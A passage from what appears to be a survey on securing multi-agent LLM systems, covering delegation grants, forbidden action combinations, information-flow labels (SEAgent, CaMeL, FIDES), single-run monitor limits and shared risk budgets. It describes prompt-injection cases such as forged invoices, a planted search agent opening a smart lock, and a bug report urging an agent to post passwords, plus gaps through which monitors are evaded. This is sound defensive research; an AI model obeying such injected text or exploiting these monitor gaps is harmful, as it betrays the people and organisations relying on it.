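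OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, is closer to what companies already run. Software can exchange one token for another that records a chain of acting parties, for example that the payments agent acts for the orchestrator, which acts for the manager. Muruaga objects that the standard does not define how a scope should shrink at each hop. A token service can still shrink it, but the company has to supply the rule. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, rate token exchange as partly meeting the need for narrowing, and their prototype issues a narrower token during each exchange.

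In 2025, South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth with an explicit token for delegation from a person to an agent. *Overlaying Governance* credits this with letting companies keep their existing identity systems, but objects that a token's contents don't change after it is issued. If a developer's coding agent passes work to a ticketing agent, the handoff needs a second token nested inside the first, and neither will reflect a later change in the developer's access.

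### Grants that the system can cancel

*DelegateGuard* stores the terms of every grant in the reference monitor's table. Each entry lists the grant's holder, purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and remaining delegation depth, and whether anyone has revoked it. Purposes nest like folders, so formatting a contract summary falls within summarising the contract. A delegated grant must stay within every limit of the original and have a smaller depth. With a depth of 1, the orchestrator could delegate to the payments agent, which could not delegate further.

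Revoking a grant also cancels every grant that descends from it. This matters because agent systems often queue tasks. If the manager cancels a job at noon and a waiting sub-agent starts its part at one o'clock, the monitor finds that an ancestor of the sub-agent's grant was revoked and refuses the action.

The evaluation used five office workflows, mostly built from templates, and small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 attacked cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of them. That blocking was close to guaranteed, since every attack named a destination outside the grant, tried to widen the grant or used a revoked one. A longer test with Qwen, in which agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, is more informative. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 to 9 out of 45, and the agents still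 completed every legitimate task.

The gain over fixed permissions is narrower. In 26 attacks that probed the limits of a grant, *DelegateGuard* and a plain list of allowed destinations each leaked three times. The list did worse in ten other cases, letting an agent act after cancellation in five and send the wrong data to an allowed destination in five. But it had no data limits or expiry, so a fuller set of fixed scopes, like the one for the purchasing system, might have prevented some of those failures. Delegation grants seem most useful for cancelling work quickly and stopping agents from creating more powerful helpers.

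The monitor also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

All nine leaks in the longer test came from the code-review workflow, where the agent legitimately posts comments that outsiders can read. *DelegateGuard* proves that no monitor ignoring a message's content and length could have prevented them without also blocking harmless comments. Such a monitor must treat a harmless comment and a stolen secret identically when the sender, purpose, data label and destination are the same.

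*Overlaying Governance* derives an agent's access from a graph of relationships. An agent may open a folder only if it meets two conditions:

1. Somebody who may open the folder has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents.
2. The agent has a live session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs.

For example, Bob is allowed to view an engineering folder and delegates that access to an agent for one hour. The agent can view the folder while it has a session in the engineering department. It loses access when the hour ends, the session closes, or the company removes Bob from the folder's viewers, and nobody has to find and replace a token. The scheme adds these rules to a company's existing permissions without changing what people may do. A delegation can also limit resources, context or depth, or require approval from several people.

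### What existing identity systems provide

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine identity and authorization standards with eight requirements for delegation between agents. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output. Four of the standards and four of the requirements illustrate the pattern:

| Standard | Traces authority back to a person | Narrows it at each hop | Ties the credential to its holder | Spreads revocation promptly |
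|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| OAuth token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE (identities for running software) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

No standard met all eight requirements, and none fully met the one on revocation. Birgisson and colleagues are more optimistic about macaroons, which can expire within seconds or require a fresh check with a revocation service. Both assessments are defensible, because macaroons can require that check but don't provide the service, which has to be run separately.

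Agent software did worse. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. The Model Context Protocol met some, for example by limiting each token to one server, but had no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and judged the others from code or documentation.

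They work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product for this market, and they based the ratings on their own reading of the standards. Their two assessments of the Model Context Protocol also disagree on revocation, key rotation and audit records. The finding that toolkits leave authorization to developers is still credible, because *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* independently reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of products.

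Their prototype combines narrowing with short-lived tokens and a check on the holder's identity. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The gap is this large because the simulation used small tasks in a large environment. The more general result is that what the sub-agent could do depended on its task, not on the size of the company's systems.

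### The specialist with more authority than its caller

All this works well when the caller has at least as much authority as the agent it calls, but in the purchasing system the caller usually has less. The fixed scope recommended earlier lets the orchestrator only assign tasks and read replies. The payments agent can only make payments, so the intersection of the two scopes is empty. The orchestrator therefore cannot delegate a payment, even though the payments agent exists because the orchestrator should not pay anyone itself.

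The records agent example avoided this only because the orchestrator started with authority to read contracts, send mail and make payments. A company could grant all of that, but it would then be giving the broadest authority to an agent that reads summaries of strangers' mail. Letting the orchestrator delegate the right to pay without being able to use it would help a little, but a hijacked orchestrator could still delegate that right for the wrong invoice.

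*Overlaying Governance* partly solves this problem by comparing a sub-agent's access with the person's, not with that of each agent in between. If the manager may read the steel contract, the records agent can read it on the manager's behalf even if the orchestrator can't. But the orchestrator still chooses what to request, so if hostile text hijacks it, it can request any contract that both the manager and the records agent may open.

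Letting the specialist act on its own rights brings back the confused deputy. Gallo proves that an authorization system cannot have all three of these properties:

- It decides by looking only at the rights an agent holds, not at how the request arose.
- Agents can hold rights of their own alongside the rights that come with a request.
- No request can cause an action that the requester had no right to cause.

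Suppose the payments agent has its own right to pay, and receives one request that began with the manager and another that began with a fraudster. A check that looks only at the agent's rights must either allow both payments or block both. Gallo would give up the first property, since agents need rights of their own to do their jobs, and have the check examine the chain behind each request.

The manager cannot operate the payment interface either, so the right delegated down the chain has to be the right to cause a payment, which Gallo counts among a person's privileges. Somebody then has to translate "may have this invoice settled" into "may transfer this amount to this account". Gallo takes the translation as given and treats one that permits too much as a policy error, which the proof does not cover.

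The usual way to make that translation safe is to put a narrow service in front of the specialist's authority. The orchestrator may submit an invoice number and nothing more. The service, which is ordinary software, then checks several conditions for itself:

1. An authorized manager approved a matching order.
2. The warehouse recorded the delivery.
3. The amount agrees with the order.
4. Nobody has already paid the invoice.

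If all four hold, it pays the account in the supplier register. The orchestrator cannot choose the amount or the recipient, so its authority to request a settlement is much smaller than authority to pay. The manager had the right to request settlement of approved invoices and delegated only that right, so attenuation holds again. The forged invoice fails, and so does a real supplier's bill for steel that never arrived. The fixed scopes would have let that bill through.

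The protection now depends on the service's conditions and on the records it consults. Felt and colleagues note that re-delegation can happen when a developer deliberately offers other apps a limited version of a powerful function but gets the limits wrong. The check is also circular if the orchestrator can create orders or edit the supplier register. The service must also not treat a requested payment as one it initiated itself. Gallo acknowledges that an agent under hostile influence might do this, starting a new chain from its own rights, and leaves the problem to whoever builds the enforcement.

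A narrow service suits some of the specialists better than others. The records agent could answer only whether the billed price matches the contract, so the orchestrator never sees the terms. The service would still need to limit the number of questions, since a caller that can try many prices will eventually find the right one. The messenger is harder to restrict this way. A payment service can compare an amount with an order, but no record specifies what a letter to a supplier should contain, and the supplier will read whatever the messenger is allowed to send.

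## The case for judging actions in combination

The messenger's letters are hard to restrict because their danger depends on what other agents have read. If the records agent has opened a rival's contract, a letter to the steel supplier may leak the rival's terms, even though the system allows both actions.

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can break a task into individually safe steps and still commit a violation. They argue that an action's security depends on its context, including what the agent has already done, so a system has to check again at every step.

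Such a check needs a record of past actions, and it matters whose actions the record covers. Suppose the monitor keeps a separate history for each agent:

| | Records agent's history | Messenger's history | One history for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lookup | Read contract | Empty | Read contract |
| After the letter | Read contract | Send mail outside | Read contract, send mail outside |

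Neither agent's history contains both halves of the leak, so a monitor that checks each history separately will miss it, just as the phone's owner missed the danger in two reasonable lists of permissions. Muruaga therefore keeps one history for the whole session in the gateway, where no agent can reset or falsify it.

### Forbidden pairs and longer sequences

The simplest composition restriction is a forbidden pair of action types, the fourth component of Muruaga's scopes. The gateway refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair in the session's history, in either order. If the messenger has already written to the supplier, the records agent can no longer open a contract, even though the letter already sent can't contain anything from the contract.

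The pair rule must stop the messenger from writing after the records agent has read a contract, even though the messenger cannot read contracts itself. Muruaga remarks that a pair has no effect on an agent that cannot perform one of its two actions, but that would be true only if each agent had its own history. Muruaga's own validation rules do protect the contract, because they require the gateway to check against the full session history.

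An attacker might leak a confidential document in several steps, by getting an agent to read it, write its contents to another file, and send that file through an internal channel. Forbidding agents to read a document and then share it with colleagues would obstruct ordinary work, so Muruaga instead forbids the sequence read, write, send. The gateway looks for these actions in that order, even when other actions come between them, so an attacker cannot hide the sequence by adding harmless steps.

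To draw up the list of forbidden combinations, a company sorts its tools into action types and lists the outcomes it wants to prevent. It then works out the shortest series of actions that produces each outcome and forbids a pair or sequence from that series. In Muruaga's tests, three to nine pairs and at most eight sequences were enough for each area of work. The list grows with the number of outcomes to prevent, not the number of tools, so a security team could plausibly review it.

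Forbidding a pair of actions can block legitimate work. In the purchasing system, the messenger has to ask the supplier about a $400 difference, which the company only knows about because the records agent looked up the agreed price. The job therefore needs both of the actions that the rule forbids in combination. Muruaga allows whoever starts the session to declare beforehand that a task needs both actions, which lifts the ban on the pair for that session. Nobody can lift the ban on a longer sequence this way. But lifting the ban on the pair also removes the protection for the rival's contract. It would be better to split the action type into "read this supplier's contract" and "read any other contract", and forbid only the second in combination with outside mail. Muruaga notes that finer action types give tighter enforcement, though somebody has to define them.

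### The soundness argument and its assumptions

Muruaga proves that composition restrictions work if the list is good enough. Let X be the set of forbidden pairs. Suppose that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires some particular pair of action types, and that X contains at least one such pair for each outcome. Then no series of allowed actions can produce any of those outcomes. The proof is by contradiction:

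1. Suppose a series of allowed actions did produce a forbidden outcome.
2. The series must then include both actions of some pair in X. Call the earlier one a and the later one b.
3. When an agent proposed b, the session's history already contained a.
4. The gateway would therefore have refused b, so the series was not allowed after all.

The same argument covers longer sequences, with b as the last action in the sequence.

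The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that the list of outcomes is complete, which nobody can verify in general. Muruaga offers a measure of coverage, but it counts only the outcomes already on the list.

The gateway also has to finish and record one decision before it begins the next. Otherwise, if the records agent and the messenger act at the same instant, it could compare both actions with a history that contains neither, and allow both. This requirement constrains a system whose agents work in parallel. Finally, the policy has to stay fixed for the session. Any exceptions must be in place before work starts, and the model's output must not be able to change them.

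### Tests of the Agentic Principal Chain

InjecAgent is a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which text returned by a tool contains instructions meant to make an agent misuse another tool. Muruaga used it to test the rules without running a model. The benchmark supplies the agent's earlier steps, and the test checks whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's next call. With no defence, every attack succeeds by construction.

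| Type of attack | No defence | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The results agree with the theorem, but they also show how fragile its main assumption is, since leaving a single pair off the list of forbidden combinations let about two fifths of the thefts through. Most of the direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the complete list. These attacks need only one action that the agent is permitted to take, such as paying a forged invoice, so there is no combination to forbid.

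A test on ASB showed that Muruaga's rules can also fail when tools are mislabeled. The rules blocked all 200 disruptive attacks and 140 of the 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two data-export tools that the classifier had labeled as writing instead of sending. The right pair was on the list, but the mislabeled tools didn't match it.

Muruaga then ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo and simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. This covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack:

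- Attacks that sent out data or money succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without a defence, depending on the area of work, and in none with it.
- Attacks that destroyed something fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.
- Attacks that manipulated something, such as a calendar, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The forbidden combinations account for most of the protection against theft. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from Muruaga's separate check that an action relates to the declared task. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, and 4 exploited a pair missing from the forbidden combinations. The simulated attacker was rather simple, because it struck at one fixed point and did not adapt when the gateway refused it.

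With this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task less often. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, its completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who gave that approval. With simulated approval, the drop ranged from zero in travel booking to 13 points in Slack.

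It is less clear what judging actions in combination adds to a good fixed policy. Muruaga ran Progent with hand-written policies on the same tasks and model. Both systems stopped every attack, and their agents completed about the same number of tasks in the two areas where usefulness was compared. But AgentDojo gives all the tools to a single agent, so it doesn't test the case where a shared history should matter most, when two agents each carry out half of a forbidden combination. The only evidence on that case comes from 99 delegation scenarios that Muruaga wrote, some of which spread a forbidden combination over several agents.

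Muruaga also admits that the history covers only one session, so an attacker can get past the gateway by having the contract read in one session and mailed in another. The attack works only if the text is kept between sessions, perhaps in a shared file or an agent's memory, which is common enough in business systems. Closing this gap would require a lasting record of where data came from.

### Following the data with SEAgent

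A rule that forbids a pair of actions, such as reading a contract and sending a letter, applies even if no information passed between them. The alternative is to track the information and allow the letter if nothing from the contract reached the agent sending it.

Ji and colleagues do this with SEAgent, a system of mandatory access control, which means that its rules apply to every agent and no agent can waive them. SEAgent draws a graph as the agents work. The user, the agents, the tool calls and the databases are its nodes, and an arrow joins two nodes when information passes from one to the other. When the reader opens an email, reports to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator instructs the payments agent, the graph contains the path

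email tool → reader → orchestrator → payments agent → payment tool

The graph covers all the agents, so dividing an attack between two of them doesn't hide it.

Every tool has five labels, which somebody assigns before work starts:

- what it acts on (something local, external or physical);
- what it does (read, write or execute);
- how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high);
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered;
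- whether that output is general or personal.

Agents have a label for trust, and databases have labels for trust and privacy. A rule then combines a path through the graph with conditions on the labels. Ji and colleagues used four rules in their tests, each of which blocks the last step of the path:

| Threat | Path | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Tool A → anything → tool B | A returns unfiltered external content; B writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity |
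| Theft by email | Tool A → anything → email tool | A returns personal data and has high sensitivity |
| Poisoned database | Database → anything → tool B | The database is unfiltered; B's sensitivity is above low |
| Untrusted agent or confused deputy | Agent A → anything → tool B | A is unfiltered; B's sensitivity is above low |

Before each tool call, SEAgent checks its rules from most specific to most general and applies the first that matches. A rule can block the call, allow it, or ask the user. A user who answers "always allow this pattern" creates a narrow exception, which takes priority from then on. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent blocks it. Forgetting a rule is therefore a greater security risk in SEAgent and a greater inconvenience in Progent.

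The rule on untrusted agents addresses a confused deputy attack that Ji and colleagues built in AIOS-AutoGen, a platform on which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a search agent from an outside source. The search agent has no access to the smart lock, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before every search, and the smart-lock agent does so. SEAgent keeps the door shut because the path from the unfiltered search agent through the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool matches the rule.

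SEAgent also handles the passage of time differently from Muruaga's gateway. It clears both the graph and the agents' contexts after each round, which consists of one user request and all the work that follows from it. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted by a web search could stay in an agent's context and affect the next request without a trace in the graph. Keeping both would cause false alarms, because the graph would link an old web search to an unrelated request for a photo. SEAgent keeps past requests and tool results in a separate store. When a later request needs them, a language model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their text along with their arrows in the graph. The origin of old data therefore stays visible, as long as the data come back through this store.

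### SEAgent's results

No attack in InjecAgent or AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.8% against one using IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. Ji and colleagues also extended InjecAgent with attacks through poisoned databases, which succeeded against the unprotected agent 50 to 80% of the time.

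False alarms were rare on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools and two (5%) of those that used three or more. Both involved Wikipedia, which Ji and colleagues had labelled as unfiltered. They suggest labelling it as trusted, which would remove these false alarms but also mean trusting a site that anyone can edit. The memory store had a mixed effect on accuracy. With it switched on, SEAgent got a higher share of tool calls right than an unprotected agent on one-tool tasks (78% against 76%) and on tasks with three or more tools (78% against 67%), but a lower share on two-tool tasks (50% against 74%).

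There is much less evidence for systems of several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused-deputy attacks, so they tested that defence only on case studies such as the smart lock. They also ran travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five, and SEAgent matched or beat an unprotected system on overall success. But they left out the labels and rules here because a language model was simulating the tools. The test shows that SEAgent's memory and bookkeeping do little harm, but it does not measure how often its rules would interrupt agents that legitimately work together.

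SEAgent's rules would constantly interrupt the purchasing system. Every invoice arrives as unfiltered external content and every payment is a sensitive action, so the rule on injected instructions would block both genuine and forged invoices. Restricting the reader to four fixed fields would not help, because the graph records only that a message passed between two agents, not what it contained. The company could make SEAgent ask the manager before each payment, or write an exception that checks the tool's arguments, which the rule language allows.

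Muruaga compared rules that forbid certain combinations with a simplified version of SEAgent, which recorded only the most sensitive data seen so far and left out SEAgent's graph. The simplified version let through 1.7% of InjecAgent's data thefts and 60% of the ASB attacks, while Muruaga's rules let through 0% and 15%. Muruaga acknowledges that the comparison overstates the gap.

### Labels on the data in CaMeL and FIDES

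SEAgent labels information sources and the connections between agents, while two other systems label the data. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), data labels most often record integrity (whether the data come from a trusted source) and confidentiality (who may see them).

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside text, such as the amount on an invoice, and returns them as values in the program. Hostile text can therefore distort a value but cannot add a step to the plan. Every value has a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the software that runs the program checks these records before each tool call.

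*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that an ordinary permission to send mail still lets an injected instruction send sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse the message because of where its contents came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks.

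Ji and colleagues found a way around CaMeL. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to let in a daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and grant access to that ID. But an attacker has added text to the message giving a different ID for the guest, the reading model returns that ID, and the attacker gets in. CaMeL's records would show that the ID came from an untrusted message, but a rule blocking such IDs would also have blocked the daughter's. A bank account taken from an invoice poses the same problem, so looking up the account in the supplier register is still the better defence.

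In FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, the model can decide its next step as it goes along. A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a set of permitted readers. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then text that draws on both x and y has the readers

R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose only the manager and the steel supplier may read the steel contract, and only the manager and the rival may read the rival's contract. Only the manager may then read a letter that draws on both, so a policy of sending data only to permitted readers would block that letter from going to the steel supplier but allow one based on the steel contract alone. A rule forbidding the pair of actions could not distinguish the two letters.

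It is hard to know what information an agent drew on when it wrote a letter. Siu and colleagues point out that the causes of an agent's action are not directly visible and have to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. The safe assumption is that everything in a model's context has influenced everything it writes, but then once the model had read the rival's contract, every later letter would have to be treated as drawing on it.

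FIDES reduces this problem by keeping data out of the context. When a tool result would restrict what the agent could do next, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model needs a fact from the data, a separate model without tools reads the variable and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

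FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Practical attacks still succeeded without those policies, even when FIDES hid data in variables, so hiding the data mainly preserves usefulness. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent under the same policies. With the policies off, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

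Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then treats the context as private. Because the comment tool accepts only public content, FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to decide.

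The release has two weaknesses that matter for a system like the purchasing one. If a developer forgets to label a tool, it counts as trusted and public, which is an unsafe default. Also, once untrusted content enters the context, the rest of the run normally stays untrusted.

Both systems also need to control what each model sees. That is practical when a company builds its own agents, but much harder when an agent comes from another firm and a gateway can observe only its tool calls. Muruaga therefore defends forbidden combinations as a coarse way to track data that works with agents nobody can inspect.

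### Violations that no single run contains

Checks based on forbidden combinations or labels cover only one run at a time. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove that such checks miss a class of violations.

Their main example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. Imagine two versions of the same day, with the same free and busy times:

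- In one, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10.
- In the other, the busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

Either offer is fine by itself, because the user is free at both times and the message gives no reason. But the choice of slot depends on the secret, so someone who knows the assistant's habits can learn about the interview. The purchasing system could leak in the same way if the orchestrator asked the steel supplier for a discount only when the rival's contract was cheaper, even though the request would not mention the rival.

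Pandey and colleagues state the rule that the assistant breaks as a condition on pairs of runs, t and t′:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the task and any other inputs that need no protection, hi is the sensitive context, and D selects the part of that context the disclosure may depend on, such as the free and busy times in this case. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the features of it that matter, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs differ only in things the agent should not reveal, the agent must disclose the same thing in both.

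The theorem follows in three steps:

1. Compare any single run with itself. Everything matches, so a system that produced only that run would satisfy the condition.
2. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag that run.
3. The same holds for every possible run, so the monitor never flags anything and catches no violation of this kind.

The argument holds however capable the monitor is, so giving it a better model would not help. The theorem matters only where the authorized information leaves the agent some choice about what to disclose. If the assistant always had to offer the earliest free slot, a monitor could check from one run whether it had done so.

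To illustrate the result, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs one action at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight of the models never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials with no leak. All nine reliably blocked an obvious attack that forwarded data to an outsider. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight recognised the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials. Most of these models therefore missed the leak because they were judging one run at a time.

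Pandey and colleagues built the leaking runs with a logic solver, so the experiment doesn't show that agents often leak in this way. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling assistant in 80 runs, they found no leak, which puts the true rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. An early analysis had seemed to find one, but only because a program counted a word in messages that were phrased differently but offered identical slots. Comparing runs can therefore mislead too, if the comparison measures the wrong features.

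They also report that a live agent based on Qwen3-30B failed in 22 of 60 runs. Each of its steps was permitted, but together they disclosed more of a calendar than the user had agreed to. Small permitted losses that add up are the main argument for a risk budget. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose still let 20 of 60 runs fail. A guard that tracked the whole run prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never failed, even without a guard. This experiment supports judging actions in combination, but the 22 failures are not cases of the theorem, because a monitor of single runs can catch them.

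The theorem concerns a single agent. It probably extends to several, because a monitor that observed everything five agents did would still observe only one run, and comparing that run with itself would work the same way. Pandey and colleagues don't examine that case.

Such leaks can still be detected despite the theorem. A company can accept false alarms, for example by stopping every outside message once an agent has read something secret, and have a person review the alarms. It can also run the agent again with only the secret changed, either during the job or in a later audit, and compare the results. Repeated runs are expensive and give only statistical evidence, because a language model may offer a different slot by chance. None of the six existing defences surveyed by Pandey and colleagues, including CaMeL and FIDES, compares runs. The survey classified each defence by its published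 design and did not test the software.

Preventing a leak is sometimes simpler than detecting one. If the component that chooses a slot receives only the free and busy times, its choice cannot depend on the interview. An orchestrator that never receives the rival's price cannot reveal it by requesting a discount, though it also cannot use that price to negotiate.

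## The case for a shared risk budget

Every check described so far approves or rejects one proposed action, even when the monitor consults the whole history first. These checks cannot limit total risk, because a rule that allows an action once will usually allow it again. Suppose each payment has a 0.02% chance of going to the wrong recipient, and the company finds that acceptable. A monitor that allows any payment at or below that level of risk will allow the thousandth as well as the first. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18% after 1,000 payments and 63% after 5,000, even though the monitor has applied its rule correctly every time.

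A company can cap some totals with ordinary permissions. The purchasing system's fixed scopes, for example, limited the payments agent to $10,000 a job. But that cap covers only one agent and one unit, and it treats every dollar alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses after the company recovers what it can. A face-value cap strict enough for the contracts will block many harmless drafts. A risk budget converts different actions to a common scale before adding them up.

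### From secret documents to risk budgets

The idea of a shared risk budget is older than AI agents. In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, criticised the rules on access to classified information. In the passages quoted in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), JASON starts from how many secret and top secret documents the country can tolerate losing in a year. That number has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk and a limit of zero would stop them all. JASON called keeping risk as low as possible "the wrong metric" and concluded that agencies should share more information until they reach the acceptable level of risk.

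Each access needs a risk value that can be subtracted from an allowance of this kind. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel wanted to judge the risk of each transaction, and considered showing someone a document once on a secure screen less risky than giving them a paper copy. Its example of a unit was a token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. The report did not say how to calculate the number of tokens for other kinds of access.

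Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, proposed a calculation. The team came from IBM and the Defense Department, and it defined risk as expected damage:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

The system allows any access whose risk falls below a "soft boundary" and refuses any above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the access but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and charges the user for the risk.

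The estimated probability of a leak depends partly on how far a document's sensitivity exceeds the reader's clearance. In one example with ten levels, a person cleared to level 5 has a 5.6% chance of giving in to temptation and leaking a level 5 document. This rises to 21% for someone cleared to level 4 and practically 100% for someone cleared to level 3. The researchers chose the formula behind these numbers to match their intuition, without data on actual leaks. They argue that all access policies rest on guesses about the future and that they at least make their guess explicit.

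Cheng and colleagues compare the user's budget to a credit card. Managers periodically weigh what each user has achieved against the risk they have spent, and adjust the credit line. Cheng and colleagues claim that the organisation's total risk stays below the sum of all the credit lines. That doesn't quite follow, because users are charged only for the part of a risk above the soft boundary, so someone could make thousands of accesses just below it without using any credit. The prototype, built for an IBM data-analysis system called System S, avoids this gap by dividing the organisation's cap among the users and deducting the entire estimated risk of each query. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises a different problem, which its scheme shares with most that rely on later review. A malicious user may do the damage before anyone takes steps to reduce it.

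In IBM's System S, only people had risk budgets, while programs ran under fixed rules. Extending budgets to software agents takes more careful accounting, since an agent can act much faster than any reviewer and can create further agents that also draw on the budget.

### The additive guarantee

A cap on expected damage treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million the same as the certain loss of $10,000. A company may prefer to cap the probability that any serious harm happens. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves that a running account can enforce such a cap even when nobody knows in advance how many agents there will be or what they will attempt.

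The company first specifies the harm, say a payment to the wrong recipient or confidential terms reaching an outsider. Let Hᵢ be the event that charged action number i causes this harm, let Fᵢ₋₁ be everything the system knew before it approved the action, and let aᵢ be the charge. The budget is δ. The proof requires two conditions:

- P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) ≤ aᵢ for every action, so no charge is too low given what the system knew;
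- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ in every possible run.

The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The chance that at least one harm happens is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, P(H₁) + P(H₂) + …. This is true of any events, because the sum counts any overlap between them more than once.
2. The overall chance of Hᵢ is the average of P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) over all the histories that might have led up to the action. It therefore cannot exceed the average charge, E[aᵢ].
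3. The sum of the average charges equals the average of the summed charges. Since the sum never exceeds δ in any run, its average cannot either.

The chance of any harm is therefore at most δ. This bound holds even if the harms are not independent and the agents choose each action based on earlier results.

Suppose 30 payments each count as 0.02% risk against the budget, or 0.6% in total, and that 0.02% is each payment's actual chance of going wrong. If no two can go wrong in the same run, the chance of at least one error is exactly 0.6%. If the errors are independent, it is about 0.598%. If all the errors have a single cause, such as a corrupted supplier register, the chance is only 0.02%, but all 30 payments then fail together. The guarantee limits only the chance of at least one error, regardless of how many payments fail, so a company that cares about the size of a loss needs a separate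 limit on it.

The budget is stricter than necessary when errors tend to coincide. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) gives the example of a 10% error budget split equally over three steps. Each step gets 3.3%, and the agent refers more cases to a person than it needs to. On a two-step system for detecting network intrusions, a sufficiently large audit of both steps together produced a bound 13.7% tighter than simple addition. With only separate certificates for each step and a limit on their overlap, the bound was 0.6% tighter. Simple addition may therefore be reasonable for companies that cannot audit all their agents together.

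Wang's theorem takes the charges as given, so its guarantee is only as reliable as they are. A risk score from a trained monitor does not automatically meet the first condition, especially if the orchestrator has selected the cases that reach the monitor.

### Charging at activation

Wang's scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, separates assigning work from granting the right to act. A new agent starts in a sandbox, an environment whose external controls make the specified harm impossible. There it can think, read material for its task and create more sandboxed agents without using any of the risk budget. It draws on the budget at activation, when it moves from work that cannot cause the specified harm to an action or permission that can.

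Consider a coding agent that has to repair a live service. It creates several helpers to diagnose the fault and draft a patch, and some of them create specialists of their own. They all work in disposable copies of the code. If one of them asks to deploy its patch, trusted software that Wang calls the governor handles the request as follows:

1. It fixes the details of the request, including the action, its arguments and the chain of agents behind it, so that nobody can alter them later.
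2. It applies the ordinary rules on permissions and destinations. If the request breaks one, the governor refuses it or asks a person to narrow it.
3. It works out the charge.
4. If the charge exceeds the remaining balance, it refuses the request or asks for a narrower version.
5. Otherwise it deducts the charge and authorizes a single execution, in one indivisible operation.

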